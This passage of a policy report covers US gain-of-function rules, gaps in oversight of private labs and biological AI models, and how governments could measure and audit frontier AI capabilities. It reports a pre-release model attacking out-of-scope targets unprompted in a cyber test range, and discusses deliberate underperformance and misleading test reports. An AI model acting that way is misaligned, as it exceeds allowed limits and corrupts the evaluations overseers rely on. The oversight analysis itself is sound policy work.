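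The draft would extend these rules to all biohazards, including natural pathogens that infect people. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which closed for comments on 19 October, also promises to remove red tape for low-risk research. Institutions would send NIH a written assurance every four years, publish their committee's membership themselves, and report every incident at level 3 or 4. NIH would learn a good deal about accidents from these documents, but less about which experiments were under way.

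### The new policy on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The controversy is about the small part of this research that might make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade vaccines. GAO found that scientists have learned from this work how pathogens infect people, but there is no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments.

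On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in dangerous gain-of-function research and a new policy within 120 days, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* page. In June, NIH told researchers how it would end or suspend such projects (*Implementation Update*, 2025). The White House finished the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces older policies that relied mainly on lists. Researchers must now ask whether work with any biological agent could produce one of seven outcomes and cause serious harm to society. The outcomes include a more harmful pathogen, resistance to treatment, easier spread, a wider range of hosts, and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen.

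The federal government can no longer fund "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which seeks or achieves such an outcome or has a substantial risk of doing so. It can still fund research that could produce such an outcome if a new independent review body finds that the research doesn't meet the definition of dangerous.

Suppose a university virologist wants federal money to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. The virologist must decide whether the project meets either definition and confirm the answer in writing. If it might meet one, the university's review committee helps write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. If the funding agency is interested, a full assessment and a plan for avoiding a dangerous result go to the independent body, which should reply within 90 days. If the work later looks as if it may meet the definition of dangerous, the virologist must stop immediately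 and tell the agency within 24 hours.

The independent body can also audit up to 25% of researchers' declarations that a project raises no concern. These audits are valuable because the system otherwise depends on researchers to identify their own work as risky.

The definitions are the weakest part of the policy. It classes a project as dangerous if there is a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome and as potentially dangerous if there is a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, but gives no figure for either. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the wording will cause confusion. The wording could also make the declarations hard to use. If one university declares twenty projects and another with similar laboratories declares two, officials will not know whether the universities do different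 research or just interpret the rules differently.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) also objects to the ban itself. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's Allen Segal argues that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning research that helps detect and treat disease.

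The policy is taking effect in stages. The independent body was due by 18 October 2026, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review committees. The policy gives two deadlines for guidance from the funding agencies, 17 November in one passage and 16 January in another. Until the guidance and the reviews are in place, the 2025 suspension still applies to potentially dangerous work, as NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also states for grant holders. Some useful projects may therefore have been on hold for about a year and a half.

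### What privately funded laboratories can keep to themselves

Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research they conduct with private funding. They report it once a year to their main federal funding agency, which passes the information to the White House. These reports are the closest thing the United States has to a national record of risky private research, but they don't cover companies that take no federal money.

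Suppose three laboratories plan the same potentially dangerous experiment, using a pathogen that is not a select agent.

| Question | University with a federal grant | Same university with a foundation's money | Company with only private money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone assess the risk? | Yes, the university and the independent body | Yes, the university | No |
| When does the government find out? | Before it funds the work | In a yearly report | Only if the company volunteers the information |
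| Can the government stop the work under the policy? | Yes, by withholding money | Not directly | No |

The White House "strongly" encourages laboratories without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that not doing so may affect their future eligibility for grants and contracts. A company funded by investors has little reason to worry about that warning. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, points out that the policy calls for further legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research. A government working group is considering what to do about private research.

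In Canada and Britain, developers' duties depend more on the pathogen than on who funds the work. Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires a licence for most work with organisms that cause human disease. Licensed laboratories must report infections that staff may have caught at work, and the public health agency publishes national figures. In Britain, a 2001 anti-terrorism law requires sites to notify the government before they keep or use certain pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must also notify the safety regulator about work with genetically modified organisms. The regulator keeps a public register of this work but can withhold sensitive details. In both countries, the company in the table could not avoid these duties by refusing public money.

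GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) compared the United States with selected G20 members and found that almost all of them had similar public guidance, although the documentation varied widely. A government with such guidance still may not know where its laboratories are.

### A national register or a single agency

GAO has recommended for years that one federal body evaluate the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but this had not happened by December 2025. A register would be a sensible first step, and could record each laboratory's location, owner, containment level and broad types of work. Officials would then know how many laboratories exist and whether their number is growing faster than the number of inspectors.

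A register wouldn't by itself reveal an illegal laboratory like the one discovered in California, whose operators had already ignored the licensing rules. The register would help more if sellers of specialised containment equipment had to check that buyers were registered.

The Federation of American Scientists wants a single government body dedicated to biosecurity. It argues that the government scatters this responsibility across dozens of agencies, each of which notices only the problems its existing powers can address. A national commission on biotechnology unanimously recommended a single body in April 2025. The federation sets seven requirements for such a body, including power over private research, remotely operated "cloud" laboratories and AI-assisted design.

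GAO's figures partly support both sides of this argument. Agencies had carried out all but nine of its 58 recommendations on pathogen research over the past decade, so gradual reform can work. But one of the nine still outstanding was the government-wide evaluation of laboratories, which is no single agency's job. The Federation of American Scientists also claims that a single agency would have introduced DNA screening in 18 months instead of two decades, but nobody can test that claim.

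Merging offices would not give the government new power over private laboratories. Congress would have to grant that power, and could grant it to an existing agency.

### Why compute thresholds miss biological AI models

Some biological AI models predict the shape of a protein or design one that attaches to a chosen target. Others learn patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text, and can estimate the effect of a mutation or write a new sequence. Researchers use these models to develop medicines and vaccines. The same abilities can be dangerous, because a model that predicts which mutations help a virus escape antibodies could assist a vaccine designer or an attacker.

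These models need far less computing than the largest language models. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has about 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual rule for training compute gives:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

Evo 2's training compute is about 2% of the American threshold for a frontier model and less than a quarter of the European threshold for systemic risk. Evo 2 would probably fall outside both laws even if it were larger, because they cover only general-purpose models.

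President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Training the biological model Evo 2 took about 22 times that many. The state laws on frontier models contain no similar threshold.

The lower threshold was also flawed because it would cover some fairly small academic projects, whatever their models could do. The H100 chip described earlier performs about 3.46 × 10^19 useful operations a day, so 10^23 operations take about 2,900 chip-days. A university group with 32 chips could do that in three months. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139,000.

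It would also miss some models that deserve attention. Training a specialised model with a billion parameters on 10^12 tokens would take only 6 × 10^21 operations, but the model might still be better than Evo 2 at one dangerous task.

The word "mainly" leaves another gap. The language model in the earlier example trained on 3 × 10^13 tokens and used 9 × 10^25 operations. If 40% of those tokens were DNA, it would have trained on more DNA than Evo 2 did. But it would not be mainly biological, and it would be just below the general threshold of 10^26, so neither threshold would cover it.

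### Reporting on training data and tests

A disclosure rule could avoid part of this problem by covering a model's training data. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that frontier companies describe their training data before training starts, including how much of it is biological sequence data. This would give officials an early sign that a general-purpose model might acquire dangerous biological abilities. Companies could share the details with the government in confidence.

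A useful report on a specialised biological model would state which groups of viruses the developer included in or left out of the training data, whether the data linked genetic changes to traits such as transmissibility, and which dangerous abilities the developer tested for.

Evo 2 shows why the report should cover tests as well as data. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data, and the model performed poorly on those viruses as a result. Other researchers then trained it on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans and restored some of the missing ability. Anyone can download Evo 2's weights, so a test of the original version is weak evidence of what the model could do after a determined user modified it. Developers who plan to publish their weights should report how the model performs after this kind of further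 training.

### Controlling access to data and models

In early 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels". Most data would stay open, and the strictest controls would apply to a small amount that could teach a model how to make a virus more dangerous, such as measurements of how particular mutations affect its spread. Researchers would have to prove their identity and might have to use the data on a secure computer system.

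Tiers would work best for new data, because nobody can recall existing copies of older data. Tiers also depend on good security. Two bills introduced in September 2026 would have the federal cybersecurity agency protect biotechnology infrastructure and genetic data, according to National Law Review. The bills deal with theft and sabotage, so they would not determine who may train a model on the data.

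Under managed access, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative has promoted, a developer controls who can use a model. For example, it could let anyone design industrial enzymes but let only verified researchers use functions related to human viruses. The developer would usually keep the weights on its own servers, where it could watch for suspicious use and withdraw access. It loses that control once it publishes the weights.

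Few developers seem to build safeguards into their biological AI models. The research group Epoch AI looked for safeguards in about 370 of these models and found them in only about 3%. Many of the models could do little harm and need no safeguards, so the figure makes the problem look worse than it is.

A 2025 study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience identified more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced for their potential for misuse. It put 13 in the highest-risk group, and eight of those were fully open. This is stronger evidence of a problem than Epoch AI's figure, although it depends on expert judgement about what each tool could do. Together, the surveys suggest that rules should focus on a few dozen models instead of hundreds.

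### Who in government would read the reports

No federal office has a clear duty to collect reports on biological AI models. The July policy mostly exempts research done entirely on a computer, even if a researcher designs a new biological agent. It applies once someone seeks federal money to make that agent. A White House group will monitor developments in AI and biology, but developers don't have to send it anything. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the virologists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey proposed in *Nature* that policies on dual-use research, meaning research that others could misuse, should reflect the risks from AI.

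S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would require a review of federal biosecurity powers that could help decide who should do this work. The director of the White House science office would have 90 days from enactment to finish the review and write a plan, then another 90 days to start carrying out the plan and advise Congress on whether to create a new agency.

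NIST would supply much of the technical knowledge. It would test screening systems and develop models that predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. The staff who build and test these models would be well placed to judge a developer's claims about its own models. NIST could also use the bill's governance sandbox to try out a reporting form with a few volunteers before anyone made it compulsory.

However, NIST would have a year to set up the sandbox, so the director's first plan would probably have to go ahead without results from it. The bill also gives no agency the power to require reports from model developers or private laboratories, so Congress would have to pass another law if the review recommended mandatory reporting.

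### Openness, cost and the risk of helping attackers

Many biologists publish their models so that others can check and improve them. Managed access could exclude capable researchers who have no well-known institution to vouch for them, especially in poorer countries. These are good reasons not to restrict most biological models, but weaker reasons not to restrict the few that could help someone make a virus more dangerous. They hardly count against disclosure, since a developer can report its data and test results and still publish the weights.

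Cost matters more for universities than for frontier companies. Belfield points out that a report would cost little compared with a frontier training run, but that comparison doesn't help an academic group with no staff to write one. If a report took $10,000 of a researcher's time, it would add about 7% to the $139,000 computing bill in the earlier example. But exempting universities would leave out many important developers. It would be better to require a short form for every model above a low threshold, and full testing only for models whose data or abilities cause concern. The funder could pay for the tests.

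The most serious objection to a detailed register is that it could help people misuse the research and models it lists. A thief could use it to find out which laboratories hold a particular virus, and an attacker could find out which model did best on a dangerous test. Entries that seem harmless on their own, such as a laboratory's address, its research topic and a recent security failure, can also be revealing when combined.

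Secrecy also has drawbacks, because people who live near a laboratory have a reasonable interest in how safely it operates. GAO found that the health department does not always tell the public how it assesses and reduces the risks of pathogen research, and recommended that the department share more. Officials could publish the number of high-containment laboratories in each state, their accident totals and the rules they must follow, while keeping pathogen inventories and dangerous test results confidential.

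## How could governments measure how fast capabilities are advancing?

A test result shows what a model could do on the day of the test. To find out how fast AI or biotechnology is advancing, officials have to repeat the same measurements over time and compare the results. In 2021, two researchers urged governments to start doing this for AI.

### What the 2021 proposal would have measured

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, argued that AI kept surprising governments because they had no steady supply of information about it. Governments publish inflation figures every month, but for AI they mostly consulted experts after something had happened.

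Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments continuously test AI products already on sale, because companies keep changing them. Tests of facial recognition were a model for this. In 2018, researchers found that several companies' systems performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The following year, NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups.

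Governments would also follow research that has not yet led to products. They could count papers on each topic, track scores on public tests, and estimate from published papers how much computing power each advance needed. Where no good test exists, they could pay for one or hold a competition, as Amazon did for warehouse robots from 2015 to 2017.

Officials could use the results of these measurements to check whether products met the law, rank them for buyers, direct research money and get early warning of new risks. For example, if AI for attacking computers was improving faster than AI for defending them, a government could put more money into computer defence.

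A footnote in Whittlestone and Clark's proposal limits governments to the information that an ordinary customer could get about a company's products. This limit made the proposal easy for companies to accept, but it works poorly now because developers publish much less about how they train their models, and their own staff may use a model for months before any customer can.

### Two British plans from 2023

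When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training compute. Two British proposals that year therefore asked companies for information they no longer published.

*Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, described several options. The government could require companies to disclose their computing, ask them to say when they began large training runs, and keep a public record of harms caused by AI. The institute also warned against relying on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The questions can leak into training data, and a high score is weak evidence of a model's effects on society.

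Mulani and Whittlestone designed a voluntary pilot in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Developers would send the government a "training run report" listing every test they had run, the results, the computing used and where it was located. They would update the report as the work progressed, ideally sending one version at least a month before training and another at least a month before release.

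Companies had just promised the British government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone thought officials would still need the reports. Companies could run tests that the government lacked the expertise to run, some facts about a model can't be learned by using it, and a report could arrive before the model was finished. The notice before training is probably the most valuable part for measuring pace, because a planned increase in computing power is an early sign of a more capable model.

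The pilot needed only three staff. That might have been enough to read reports from a handful of companies, but not to repeat their tests. Mulani and Whittlestone worried that companies would run fewer tests if bad results could be used against them. They suggested assurances about how officials would use the information, possibly including protection from liability.

### Who tests models now

Britain went further than either plan. It set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test some frontier models before release, with the developers' cooperation, so they see more than a customer would.

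The American counterpart is CAISI, which officials recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Five companies let it test their models, but three of them, Google, xAI and Microsoft, agreed only in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026). The details of the May agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

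CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, July 2026). The head of NIST, its parent institute, now also runs the centre.

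The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked its staff to report informally to a presidential office. Critics fear officials could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. The missing reports are the more immediate problem for measuring progress, because outsiders can't tell how fast capabilities are advancing from a series with gaps.

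The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, separately requires officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, not from public release, and a developer could offer much less time.

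The order doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, or AI research done by AI. An official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was finished but would not describe it (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

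Most other governments have less capacity to test models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. It used only public information, so it may have missed classified testing.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR, a non-profit, finds out how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

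This makes very different models comparable. METR estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic and the British institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

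A long time horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace a person for that long. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real work, and the 50% success rate used to measure the horizon is too low for work where mistakes have serious consequences. The trend over time is more informative than any single measurement.

METR's tasks are now too easy for the best models. In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Officials may therefore be unable to tell from METR's chart whether a model has a 20-hour horizon or a 60-hour one.

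Longer tasks would help for a while. Suppose that METR or a government wrote 50 new tasks of 40 hours each and paid three experts $100 an hour to complete every one:

50 × 40 × 3 × $100 = $600,000

That is 6% of CAISSI's annual budget, excluding the cost of writing the tasks or running the models. Even a task set that raised the ceiling tenfold, from 16 hours to 160, would last only about 13 months if horizons doubled every four months. A government that relies on this measure has to keep paying for new tasks.

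### Cyber test ranges and secret questions

A cyber test range is a simulated computer network, closed off from the internet. Testers give a model a foothold or a goal, let it try to break into the machines, and record how far it gets. The results are easier to interpret than a score on written questions because breaking into a network is close to the harm that officials want to prevent.

The British institute reported in September 2026 on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model completed a simulated attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked it to make this attack, and the targets were outside its assigned scope. The figure therefore reflects both the model's ability to carry out the attack and its tendency to try, so officials should be careful about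 comparing it with results from tests that ask for an attack.

Officials need results from tests with the model's safeguards on, which show what an ordinary user could do, and with them off, which show what a thief with the model's weights could do. They should keep the two sets of results separate. A simulated network may lack staff who would notice an intruder, so a model's success there is weaker evidence about a well-defended bank than about a neglected office network.

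Written tests are cheaper to run, but only work if the questions stay secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. Most answers could help with either legitimate or harmful work. About 30 models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, which leaves room to measure further progress. The models also usually answered questions they had identified as possibly dangerous.

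Scale sells training data to AI developers, so the government should be able to check that none of the test questions reach them. NIST announced its own testing platform in July, which will grade models in selected areas on data reserved for testing (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

### How much AI research AI does

If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, progress could speed up. Measuring their share of that work might therefore give earlier warning than testing the finished model.

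Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic had also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The figures differ so much because writing code is only part of research, and a company could choose to report whichever sounded more impressive or less alarming.

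Anthropic wrote the definition, supplied the evidence and used its own models to rate the work, though the figure may still be right. Another company could use "leads" to mean a quite different degree of independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs based on trust in an institution instead of verifiable evidence, and the objection seems to apply here too. Signatories to the White House accord of 29 September likewise agreed to monitor their own models' capabilities during training and deployment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

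A share also becomes less useful as it approaches 100%. Anthropic's 26% could double only once, to 52%, even if research kept accelerating. The figures on unsupervised work and human review discussed earlier would probably remain useful for longer.

### What can officials measure in biology?

An AI model may answer laboratory questions correctly and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. The most direct way to test whether it helps is a controlled trial, in which researchers randomly give some people access to AI and compare their work in a real laboratory with that of people without it.

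*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes the largest such trial so far. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks similar to those needed to make a virus from its genetic material. About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and the group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI modestly reducing the success rate, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

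The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into capable virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6% to 12%, researchers would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models, and because trials take months to run and write up, their results will always lag behind the newest models.

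DNA synthesis is easier to track because suppliers publish prices. But price is a poor measure of danger once it is low. At 7 cents a letter, the 1,200-letter order in the earlier example would cost $84. Halving the price again would hardly matter to a malicious buyer, because skill and access to a laboratory are much bigger obstacles.

The record for the longest synthetic genome is even less useful, because a genome's length is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In 2002, scientists set the first record with a genome of about 7,500 letters, that of poliovirus, which can paralyse people. They made a bacterial genome of about 1.1 million letters in 2010 and one of about 4 million in 2019. The record grew more than 140-fold in the first eight years and less than fourfold in the next nine, so progress in length seems to have slowed.

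Better indicators would show what people outside specialist laboratories can do. NIST could ask manufacturers once a year how long a sequence their benchtop synthesizers can make accurately, how many machines they have sold and how much skill the machines require. A large increase in that length would be a reason to review the screening rules, particularly if the machines could make whole genes that users once had to order.

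### How often do officials need a report?

The right interval depends on how fast the thing being measured grows:

growth between reports = 2^(interval ÷ doubling time)

| Time between reports | Growth if horizons double every four months | Growth if they double every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Three months | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| Six months | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
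| One year | 8 times | 17 times |

If an annual report describes a model that can do two-hour tasks, the best models could be doing 16-hour tasks by the next report, or 34-hour tasks at the faster rate. Officials would then be applying rules written for the first model to models that can do much longer tasks.

Quarterly reports, which California already requires for risks from internal use, seem about frequent enough. But if each report takes a month to prepare, its figures will be four months old just before the next one arrives, which is long enough for time horizons to double even at the slower rate. Monthly reports would be more current, but much of each one would repeat the last, and a team of three might struggle to read them all.

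Progress also comes in jumps, because developers release a new model every few months. METR's estimates rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released less than three months later. Both figures are uncertain, but a jump of that size could happen just after a quarterly report. Developers should therefore have to report regularly, and sooner if a result crosses a set threshold.

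For DNA synthesis, annual reports are probably enough. Prices and machines change more slowly than AI models, and suppliers already report suspicious orders individually.

### A simple alert

An alert needs a measurement, a value that triggers it, someone to receive it and an agreed response. The trigger values below are illustrative, and officials would have to adjust them as they gained experience.

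| Indicator | Trigger | Who is told | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 50% | Three times the last quarterly value, or above the longest length the test can measure reliably | CAISSI and the UK AI Security Institute | Retest on longer, secret tasks within 30 days |
| Cyber range, with safeguards off | A complete attack in at least 20% of 100 runs | NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency | Defenders get early access and fix weaknesses before wider release |
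| Human review of changes to training | The share reviewed halves between reports | Commerce Department | Officials question staff and examine a sample of changes |
| Laboratory trial | The whole 95% interval shows that AI helps | Health department and, in confidence, DNA suppliers | Developers restrict the relevant abilities to verified users, and suppliers tighten screening |

The horizon trigger is set at a tripling because horizons would roughly double every quarter at METR's faster estimate. A doubling trigger would set off the alert in a typical quarter, and officials would learn to ignore it. Claude Mythos Preview would still have triggered the alert in May because its horizon was beyond the range METR could measure.

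More runs make the cyber trigger less prone to false alarms. A model that succeeds 6.3% of the time has about a 13% chance of at least two successes in ten runs, which would set off a false alarm. In 100 runs, its chance of reaching 20 successes is well below 1 in 10,000. If the British institute's September test had been the one in the table, GPT-6 Astra would have triggered the alert and GPT-5.6 Sol would not have.

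The 2025 laboratory trial would not have triggered an alert, because the interval around its estimate included zero and even a small negative effect. But this should not reassure officials, since a small trial can easily miss a real effect. They could set a second, lower trigger that leads only to a larger trial.

A developer could keep a model's test results below a trigger by testing it badly or making it underperform. Officials would therefore need to run some tests themselves or have independent auditors run them.

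### Could governments act on an alert?

A cyber alert is probably the easiest to act on, because a government can strengthen its defences without any power over the developer. The June order set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software weaknesses and coordinate repairs with industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The order also lets officials and developers choose trusted partners, such as a power company, to receive a covered model early, and a month's warning could be very useful to them.

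However, American officials could not use the order to delay a release, because it expressly rules out any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that President Trump cancelled the signing of a nearly identical draft in May after an overnight campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. A company facing a costly delay would probably lobby at least as hard, and its case would be easier to make because it would concern only one model and one disputed test result.

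A 30-day review is also too short for biology, because it leaves time for little more than written tests and interviews with experts. The 90-day review in an earlier draft might have been enough for a laboratory trial like the one in 2025, but not for a careful analysis of the results.

Britain's institute has more money than its American counterpart and still publishes results, but no British law on frontier AI lets officials act on them. The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of the three. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market or restrict its availability there, although it gained these enforcement powers only recently.

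Whittlestone and Clark foresaw that a government might create a measurement body with no connection to the officials who make decisions. They suggested starting with small projects that answered a question some department had already asked. The same approach would suit alerts. Before the first alert, the NSA, the Commerce Department and the developers could agree in writing what each would do in the 30 days after it, and rehearse the plan with an old model's results. The agreement would still be voluntary, but a company that broke it would have to explain why it had changed its mind after seeing the result.

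## How can anyone check that the reports are true?

Most of what officials know about a frontier model comes from the company that built it. An outside checker can ask three different questions about the company's account:

- Compliance: did the developer follow its own safety framework?
- Accuracy: are its statements about its models and tests true?
- Adequacy: are its safeguards good enough for the risk?

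A developer can follow its framework and report honestly even if its testing is inadequate. For example, a framework might promise one day of testing for biological risks when a proper test would take three weeks. A company that tests for one day and reports the results honestly has still complied and told the truth.

### Which check answers which question?

| Check | Main question | Status in early December 2026 |
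|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | Compliance | Illinois requires it from 2028; the FRONTIER Act would too |
| Assessment by an IVO | Adequacy | The FRONTIER Act would require it |
| Evaluators working inside the company | Accuracy | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised it |
| Government examination | Adequacy | Testing is voluntary; some proposals would make it compulsory |
| Whistleblowing | Accuracy | Some state laws protect employees; a federal bill is pending |

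In Illinois, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law and examines its internal controls, according to National Law Review. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. Because the law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, a thorough audit should check the accuracy of some of the company's statements. But the auditor does not have to decide whether the company's framework is strict enough.

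The FRONTIER Act would add that judgement for the largest developers. Under the July U.S. House text, an IVO would assess their safeguards continuously and report at least every six months, covering both internal use and released models. The IVO would also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is partly a value judgement, because no test can determine how much medical progress would justify a small chance of an epidemic.

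In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the non-profit advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that companies would make that judgement first, using their own cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to release a risky model. Under the bill, an IVO would report on a schedule rather than with each release, so its opinion could arrive after customers had started using the model. But an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

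Evaluators who work inside a company can watch decisions as staff make them, instead of reconstructing them from records a year later. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. The White House accord later that month also promised external auditors at six companies.

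All of these promises are voluntary, and a company that invites evaluators in can presumably ask them to leave. The evaluators' value will depend on whether they can see every model and publish their findings without the company's approval. They may also become less independent if they come to think of the developers as colleagues.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, would start with government examiners. Some would test the models, and others would inspect each developer's safety practices, much as Federal Reserve staff continuously supervise the largest banks. The two groups would complement each other, since testers can find that a company ignored a danger threshold and inspectors can find that it never ran the test.

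ARI would let private organisations take over some compliance work later, but officials would always judge adequacy. That division seems right because an auditor can compare a company's conduct with a written promise, but an accountable government should decide how much risk the public should accept.

A narrower bill, the American AI Security Act, focuses on testing before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to their models and safety tests, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological risks.

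### Checking one claim about biology

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 42% on a secret test of 200 questions about fixing failed virology experiments. That is below the 50% that the developer's framework sets as the danger threshold for biology. Staff must run the test before anyone uses the model for ordinary work.

The auditor needs the version of the framework that applied on the day of the test, in case the company changed the threshold afterwards. The auditor also needs proof that the company tested the same model it released. Matching digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights files can provide this, because changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The auditor also needs dated logs of every test run, including runs the company left out of its report.

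If the logs show that staff began using the model on 1 March but did not test it until 10 March, the company has broken its framework, regardless of how the model scored on the test.

The auditor then repeats the test. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can score badly even if it has the knowledge, so the auditor needs a version without those refusals. The auditor also lets the model search the scientific literature and try each question several times, as a determined attacker would. This time the model scores 54%.

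With 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the company's result is consistent with a true score of 35–49% and the auditor's with 47–61%. The company may have made an honest mistake by testing the model without a search tool. The framework did not say how hard the testers had to try.

Interviews can help settle whether the mistake was honest. Suppose a biologist at the company says that an early run with the search tool scored 53%, and that a manager then told the team to remove the tool. The reported 42% is still a real result, but the claim that the model is below the threshold now looks misleading. An auditor who saw only the final report would have missed the earlier run and the manager's instruction.

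An IVO would then have to consider whether the company's safeguards are adequate. The company might already restrict biology questions to verified researchers, in which case a score of 54% could be acceptable. But if it plans to publish the model's weights, anyone could later remove those restrictions. The IVO should also ask to test any stronger model that staff are already using, since the same safeguards may not be enough for it.

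The July bill would give IVOs timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff and systems. An IVO would have to state any material limits on that access in its report, so readers could see what the company had withheld. Compliance auditors would have similar access, but the developer could restrict note-taking and copying and require them to work at its offices. Those restrictions protect secrets, but they could also stop an auditor from taking away the 200 answers to analyse them properly.

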